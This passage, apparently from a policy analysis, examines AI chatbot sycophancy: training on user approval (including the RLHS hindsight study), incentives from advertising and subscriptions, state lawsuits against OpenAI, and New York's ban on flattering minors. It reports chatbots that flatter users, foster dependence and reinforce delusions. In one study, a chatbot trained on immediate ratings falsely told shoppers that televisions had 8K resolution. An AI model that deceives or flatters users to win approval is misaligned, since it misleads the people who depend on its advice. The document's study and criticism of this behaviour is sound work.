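These ratings also cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how those people would have rated a more candid reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite this kind of advice. They had Claude write 32 replies to each prompt and picked those the reward model scored highest. This barely changed the rate of harmful replies, which means the reward model was less biased than raw ratings would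 suggest but did little to correct the behaviour.

### Letting raters see what happened

Another approach is to ask for the rating after the rater has seen the result of the advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, the customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which products meet it. The customer talks to the chatbot and then buys one of three products or nothing.

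The researchers scored each decision by how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored:

lowest price of a suitable product / price paid

Someone who paid $1,000 when a suitable television cost $800 would therefore score 0.8.

A larger language model played the customers and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. It compared pairs of conversations as soon as they ended to train one version of the chatbot, and only after seeing how the purchase turned out to train the other, a method the researchers call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). As training on immediate ratings progressed, customers became more satisfied but made worse decisions. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

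Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of the two chatbots in the shopping task. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
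| Score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to a company. With about 100 people per chatbot, a difference of 0.05 points could easily be due to chance, so a company running an A/B test on immediate ratings could not have distinguished a good advisor from one that misled its customers. The measure in the second row would have made the choice easy. The results also suggest that candour need not reduce approval much, at least when people are shopping and their pride isn't at stake.

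The theory behind the method is sensible. An advisor that is rated immediately can raise its rating by making the customer too hopeful. If the rating instead depends on an outcome simulated separately, without access to what the advisor said, the advisor gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulation is wrong.

A simulation biased toward predicting that small businesses succeed, for instance, could still reward a chatbot for encouraging them. Whether a television has the required resolution is a matter of fact, but a simulation of what happens after someone confronts their sister is mostly guesswork. The effect on sycophancy was also small. On a standard test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the hindsight version 0.667.

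Real outcomes would be better than simulated ones, and a company could collect them by asking users some months later how their plans had gone. Anthropic has suggested follow-up interviews with people who sought guidance, but for research, not training. Many users wouldn't reply, and those who did couldn't say how different advice would have worked out. Even so, a model might learn more about business plans from a few thousand honest reports of failed businesses than from millions of thumbs-up ratings.

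### Satisfied and dependent

In 2025 OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which is a weaker form of the same idea. This postpones the rating, but a person may stay satisfied because they have come to depend on the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude compulsively, even on whether to eat or shower first, and who dismissed therapy or family as inadequate. Such users might give excellent ratings for years.

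A company that relied on long-term satisfaction would therefore need measures that can move in the opposite direction from satisfaction, such as whether users still make decisions without the chatbot or talk to friends about their problems. It could also consult people other than the user. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour.

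### Advertising beside the answer

Better training signals cost money and may drive users away, so it matters how a company earns its revenue. According to Total Retail, Sam Altman said in 2024 that he thought of advertising as a "last resort". But in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads, and the first tests began in February with American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month.

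OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reported at the end of August that advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year. By late October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the number of countries with ads at 89. (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* has 83.) According to The Daily Upside, OpenAI had told people in April to expect $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026, so it still had reason to seek more revenue.

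OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that advertisements do not influence answers, that they always appear separately with a label, and that advertisers cannot see conversations. It also states that OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the system matches advertisements to the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to advertising, and that it excludes sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

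The separation of ChatGPT's advertisements from its answers has some technical basis. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply while another looks for a suitable advertisement. This resembles the wall between analysts and bankers and should make it harder for a particular advertiser to buy a favourable answer.

It does not remove the general incentive to agree. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or bid for results such as purchases. If someone asks whether to buy an expensive exercise bike, a reply that calls it a great investment makes the advertisement underneath more valuable, even if the model had no information about the advertisement. If managers compared versions of ChatGPT by advertising revenue, they could end up choosing the one that encourages people to spend. OpenAI's rules seem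 to forbid this, but only someone who could see its release decisions would know whether the company follows them.

The promise about time spent also doesn't cover how often people return. OpenAI has long tracked this, and more frequent visits bring more chances to show advertisements. OpenAI said in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about the advertisements but is weak evidence about sycophancy, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the approving chatbot more.

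Outsiders could test part of the claim of independence. Free users may turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages, so researchers could send the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and compare the answers. This would show whether a model favoured advertisers' products only when advertisements were showing, but not whether it had become more encouraging to all users.

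### What a subscription rewards

Anthropic decided against advertising. Its *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers can simply explore the causes, while one that depends on them has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic adds that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company when people spend more time with Claude and return more often, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. It also expects advertising, once introduced, to spread as managers build it into revenue targets.

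Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and contracts with businesses, and says that Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer. That is too generous to subscriptions. Under a flat monthly fee, long conversations cost the company computing power and bring in nothing extra, so it has less reason than an advertiser-funded rival to keep people talking. But it still needs them to renew, and renewals are worth a great deal. If a subscriber renews each month with probability r, the expected number of payments is:

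1 / (1 − r)

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month. If 95% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber pays 20 times, or $400 in total. If 96% renew, the average rises to 25 payments, or $500, which is a quarter more revenue per subscriber. Flattery would therefore be very profitable if it persuaded even one more subscriber in a hundred to stay each month, and an A/B test could show whether it does.

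Subscriptions may currently be a stronger temptation than advertising. Advertising revenue is running at $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar for each of more than a billion weekly users, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. The comparison is rough because advertisements do not reach every country or plan, but turning a free user into a paying one is clearly worth far more than showing that user a few more advertisements. Companies can also combine the two sources of revenue, as Go subscribers both pay and see advertisements.

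| Source of revenue | What brings in more money | Likely effect on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | More visits, clicks and purchases | Rewards engagement and encouragement to buy |
| Flat subscription | New subscribers and renewals | Rewards whatever makes people stay, including flattery |
| Fees for each use | More requests from developers | Depends on what the developers' own customers want |
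| Contracts with businesses | Renewal by the manager who signs | Rewards accuracy where the business checks the work |

### Customers who check the work

Businesses look like better customers for a candid advisor because they can test its work. A software firm can run the code, and a bank can try a model on old loan applications whose outcomes it knows. Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses in 2026 fit this explanation, although firms may have chosen Claude for its speed, price or coding skill. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, software development made up about 40% of conversations on Claude's consumer service and carried very little risk of distorted judgment.

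But some of what businesses buy is hard to check. A manager who asks for comments on a strategy may enjoy agreement as much as anyone, and an employer who chooses an assistant by asking staff which one they like is relying on the same kind of signal as a thumbs-up button. A shop may want the chatbot it pays for to flatter customers so that they feel good about buying.

The terms in buyers' contracts would be better evidence. If hospitals and law firms began to demand limits on inappropriate agreement, or refused updates that failed a sycophancy test, AI companies would start to earn revenue directly from candour. Consumers should benefit too if a company trains one model for everybody.

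### Promises that competitors can test

OpenAI's experience in late 2025 shows how competition can weaken a company's commitment to making its AI less eager to please. After releasing a less agreeable model and losing ground to Google, OpenAI set a target for daily users and asked for better use of user signals. The company still faces commercial pressure. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) describes it as needing to justify a valuation of $852 billion before an expected share offering.

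A voluntary promise is more likely to last if breaking it would be obvious. Anthropic has publicly promised to keep advertisements out of Claude, and anyone who opens Claude can see whether it carries them. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign, which had the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic would look foolish if it reversed the decision after that campaign, though it has said only that it would explain its reasons if it had to reconsider.

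Competition can support this kind of promise, because a company can win customers by keeping it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google had no current plans to follow OpenAI by putting advertisements in its Gemini app.

A promise about training is much easier to abandon. If Anthropic stopped writing training scenarios about one-sided quarrels, or OpenAI gave the thumbs-up a little more weight, users would not see the change, and many would like the new model better. Outside tests of every release would make such a promise more credible. A company could also commit in its contracts to tell large customers when it changes how it uses user approval in training. Individual subscribers have less bargaining power, and those who enjoy flattery have no reason to use it.

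## Lawsuits and statutes aimed at agreeable chatbots

On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, each in its own state courts. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states say ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they also claim the chatbot's agreeableness and simulated compassion encouraged people to spend more time with it.

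No court seems to have ruled on these allegations yet. The eight states did not reach them independently. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states share the same lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The states are in effect arguing one case before eight courts, so a defeat in one would not end the others.

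The suits rely mainly on consumer-protection laws, which forbid companies from selling a dangerous product and lying about it. A jury may therefore have to decide whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT, which is easier than deciding how agreeable a chatbot should be. The states say OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately. The HH episode could help them, because OpenAI's published rules prohibited flattery while the company had no pre-release test for it.

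The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and stronger protection for users, and to award civil penalties and damages. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values, though this demand has little to do with flattery.

OpenAI replied that it had already built in parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the company adds that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or similar purposes. An average gives little information about the few heavy users who are most likely to come to harm. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that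 all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Common Sense Media has since said that some of that version's protections don't work as intended.

OpenAI also wants rules that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". This position is self-interested but has some merit, because if a court made only ChatGPT less agreeable, users who disliked the change could go to a competitor. Similarly, the 2003 settlement reduced bias at the twelve banks it covered but not at others.

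### From private suits to state ones

Families and individual users went to court first. In 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, blaming his death on his conversations with ChatGPT. By spring 2026 there were roughly a dozen such cases, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. Most claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024 despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The number of cases had grown to dozens by October.

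In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", as Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports. According to a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, such outputs have harmed children, the elderly and the mentally ill, as well as people with no earlier vulnerability.

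On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint also names Sam Altman personally and has ten counts, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and, according to the privacy group EPIC, a court order to stop OpenAI from presenting ChatGPT as safe.

The states have a recent success to copy. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. In August 2026 a judge added $567 million, for a total of $942 million. The same month, Meta agreed to a settlement with nearly every state that could cost it up to $18 billion, and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Unlike the New Mexico verdict, the settlement is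 not a finding against Meta, and neither concerns chatbots.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, is also investigating. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. A subpoena is a demand for information, not an accusation, but Anthropic has said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

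### New York's ban on flattering minors

New York has gone further than any of these suits by banning the behaviour itself for users under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051 on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to this group, including generating outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user".

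The ban was originally narrower. The bill the New York State Senate received in January covered only outputs that put flattery or sycophancy above "the user's safety". Under that wording, a chatbot could have told a 15-year-old that a mediocre poem was brilliant, because nobody's safety was at stake. The final version drops the safety condition, so the ban might cover such praise.

Despite the word "companion", the law covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation. It exempts customer-service bots, tools that businesses use internally, and research or technical assistants that cannot discuss anything else. ChatGPT would not qualify for the last exemption because it can discuss almost anything.

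The law may also affect adults. A company may offer the twelve features to a New York user only after confirming by an approved method that the user is not a minor, and the user's word is not enough. The company could check everyone's age, or it could give the less flattering version to anyone who hasn't proved theirs. If enough adults refused to be checked, a more candid chatbot, or at least one that praises less, would become the default for them too.

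Two other items on the list affect candour in opposite ways. Companies may not use personal information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This could reduce sycophancy, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that showing a model the user's profile increased inappropriate agreement. But losing that information also makes the chatbot less useful as an advisor. Companies also may not let the chatbot present outputs as its personal opinions. Read literally, that would stop it from telling a teenager, "I think this is a bad idea." It could still list the plan's risks, but a list is easier to ignore than a direct opinion.

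The law defines neither flattery nor sycophancy. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection and AI, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council's lobbying memo against an earlier draft, gives the example of an AI tutor that says a pupil did a great job on an answer. The Business Council represents companies that would have to comply, but the example is fair, because the praise is accurate if the answer was good.

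A workable definition would have to compare the praise with the quality of what the user wrote or planned. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader does this by first checking whether the user's claim is valid. A court could do the same for arithmetic homework, but would have trouble with a quarrel between friends. New York's attorney general can write detailed rules under the law and could use them to limit enforcement to cases with a clear answer, such as praise for work that is plainly wrong.

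### What other laws regulate

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). The law doesn't mention flattery. It requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if users might otherwise think it was a person. Companies must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break.

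A three-hour reminder would rarely appear if teenagers really spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. It might still reach the few who need it most. But it doesn't change the chatbot's advice, and a teenager who takes the break can come back for more praise.

Other states have passed similar laws. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 chatbot laws enacted before New York's ban and marks only one, Washington's HB 2225, for sycophancy. It also has a separate category for limits on engagement techniques. Common examples are bans on chatbots urging users to stay, discouraging breaks or rewarding long sessions.

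These bans cover the most obvious tricks for keeping people online. A company could follow all of them and still gain from an agreeable chatbot, because a flattered user may come back without urging.

The European Union's AI Act, which does protect adults, prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That might cover a chatbot built to make lonely people dependent on it. The ban would be hard to apply to a model that became sycophantic because a company gave thumbs-up ratings slightly too much weight, since nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

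### Damages against the gain from flattery

A company that cares only about money will reduce flattery if it expects to pay more in damages and penalties than the flattery earns. The following numbers are invented. Suppose, as in the earlier subscription example, that a more agreeable model raises the average subscriber's total payments from $400 to $500. With a million subscribers, the company gains:

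1,000,000 × $100 = $100 million

Suppose that the same flattery contributes to 20 disasters, such as a suicide or a psychotic breakdown, and that a fifth of the victims or their families sue and win $5 million each:

20 × 0.2 × $5 million = $20 million

The company is still $80 million ahead. The average award would have to reach $25 million before flattery stopped paying.

If bad decisions encouraged by flattery also cost each subscriber an average of $150 in ordinary losses, the total harm is $150 million, more than the company gained. But hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $150, and most of these people won't know that the advice caused their loss. Lawsuits therefore put most pressure on companies to prevent rare, severe harm and very little to prevent small losses, even when those are common.

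Companies may therefore find it cheapest to avoid the 20 disasters by detecting conversations about suicide or delusions and handling them separately. That would be well worth doing and could save lives. But the model could still praise other users' business plans, and the company would keep nearly all of its $100 million.

A minimum award can make small claims worth bringing. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 each, plus their lawyers' fees. If a similar rule covered sycophancy and one subscriber in ten won a claim, the company in the example would owe $100 million and its gain would disappear.

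New York relies on fines instead. Its first draft let injured people sue, but the final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation. What this means for a company depends on how a court counts. Suppose New York minors ask a chatbot for personal guidance in 100,000 conversations, and it flatters them in 9%, the rate of sycophancy that Anthropic's grader found in Claude's guidance conversations. If every such conversation is a violation, the maximum fine is:

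100,000 × 0.09 × $25,000 = $225 million

If the decision to release a flattering model counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $25,000. The law does not define how violations are counted, so the total penalty could be trivial or ruinous.

The attorney general can also ask a court to take away any profits from a violation, which fits the problem well because it removes the gain directly. The company's own A/B tests could show how large the gain was, if they compared how many users stayed with the flattering model and with a more candid one. But a company that expects to escape detection half the time would still profit on average if its only penalty were returning the profits when caught, so the law needs fines as well.

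### Proving that flattery did the harm

OpenAI will probably argue that people who came to harm were in crisis before they used ChatGPT. This will be true in some cases, but in many nobody will be able to tell whether it is.

A company can cause a good deal of harm without any single victim being able to prove it. In another invented example, 1,000 people with risky business plans consult a candid chatbot and ten of them lose their savings. Another 1,000 people consult a flattering one and 15 lose their savings. For any one of those 15, the chance that the flattery made the difference is:

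(15 − 10) / 15 ≈ 33%

An ordinary civil claim requires the plaintiff to show that the flattery more likely than not caused the loss. On these figures alone, all 15 claims would fail, even though the company had ruined five people. Chat records could help some plaintiffs, for instance by showing that a man had decided to drop his plan before the chatbot persuaded him to go ahead.

Under the first draft of New York's law, if a chatbot encouraged a minor to do something self-destructive and the minor did it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot had contributed unless the company could show otherwise. The Business Council objected that this shifted the burden of proof to companies, and the final law omits the presumption.

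States have an easier task under consumer-protection law. When they seek civil penalties, they can usually focus on what a company told the public, without tracing each person's injury. A company can reduce its risk by making the product match its promises or by making fewer promises. If it stopped publishing rules against flattery, it would be harder to accuse of breaking them, and outsiders would lose a standard to hold it to.

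The lawsuits could be useful even if the states lose, because both sides can normally demand documents before trial. If the A/B results for HH were disclosed this way, other companies' lawyers would see how such a record looks in court. Some would advise their clients to test for sycophancy, and others might advise them not to record the results.

### Praise as protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to regulate speech, and OpenAI is likely to argue that it protects ChatGPT's outputs. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Character.AI and Google have since settled several suits over chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*,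 so higher courts will not rule on the question in those cases.

New York's ban looks more vulnerable to this objection than the eight states' suits. The ban allows a chatbot to criticise a teenager's essay but may penalise praise for the same essay, and American courts are suspicious of laws that depend on what a speaker says. False claims about a product's safety get much less legal protection, which is one reason for states to sue over OpenAI's advertising and public statements.

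A law could also regulate how a company trains and selects its models, for example by requiring a sycophancy test before release or forbidding the use of minors' thumbs-up ratings as a reward signal. Companies would probably challenge such a law too, but a state could more plausibly defend it as a rule about product design.

### Audits, reports and recalls

California's legislators removed an independent audit requirement from SB 243 before passing it in 2025. In September 2026, however, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children every year, publish the assessments and undergo independent audits, as Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, adds that the law bars emotionally manipulative behaviour.

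If AI companies can choose their own auditors, these audits may be no stricter than the old ones in Gujarat. A child safety audit could also miss ordinary sycophancy, since praise for a weak college application doesn't look dangerous.

SB 243 requires companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the company is good at noticing distress, and a company that never noticed it would report zero.

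Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) found a similar weakness in figures that OpenAI published voluntarily on conversations about mental health. OpenAI chose the categories itself and warned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, so nobody could use the figures to check whether things were improving. A reporting law would need to set the definitions and keep them unchanged for several years.

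Georgetown Law proposes 17 measures and expects few companies to adopt them unprompted, because they may reduce revenue. Several address the kinds of decisions that led to HH. Companies would keep decisions about model safety separate from efforts to increase revenue. They would also publish how they approve releases, with a record of who authorised each one. They would commit to publishing sycophancy test results before a release, and would stop rewarding executives for design choices that retain users at the expense of safety.

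The bonus rule resembles the ban on paying analysts out of banking revenue and has the same weakness. An executive who owns shares in an AI company will profit from user growth whatever the bonus scheme rewards. Publishing test results in advance seems more promising, because customers, journalists and state lawyers could see that a model was flattering before the company released it.

Georgetown Law also suggests recalling chatbots whose sycophancy a company cannot control, and notifying users who received harmful sycophantic replies. Notification could give users some of the feedback that advice usually lacks. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about a business during the HH episode might learn a month later that the model had been too approving, perhaps before spending all his savings. Because a general apology would be easy to delete, the notice would have to identify the affected conversation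 and, ideally, include a new answer.

### Young users and overcautious advice

Most of the American laws give their strongest protections to minors. Politicians of both parties readily agree on protecting children, and New York's S9051 passed the state Assembly unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. But adults are more likely than teenagers to put a lot of money into a bad business or leave a marriage on a chatbot's advice, and New York's law doesn't limit how much a company can flatter users it has verified as adults.

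Even for minors, the safest response may be to withhold advice. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he feared its broad restrictions could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on such chatbots for minors. The Business Council makes a similar argument about New York, and adds that the loss would most hurt pupils who use AI because their families can't afford a tutor. New York's final law dropped some of the provisions the Council objected to, including a ban on words such as "I" and "me", but it still has no exemption for education.

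A ban on flattery also punishes chatbots only for being too positive, as the Dodd-Frank Act did with credit rating agencies. A shy 16-year-old who asks a chatbot whether to enter a science competition could get a list of everything that might go wrong and decide not to enter.

Regulators could reduce this risk by sending a chatbot matched pairs of strong and weak essays, or sound and unsound plans, and checking whether its replies distinguished between them. New York's attorney general could use such a test to decide which companies to pursue, but the law would still not penalize a chatbot for being too discouraging.
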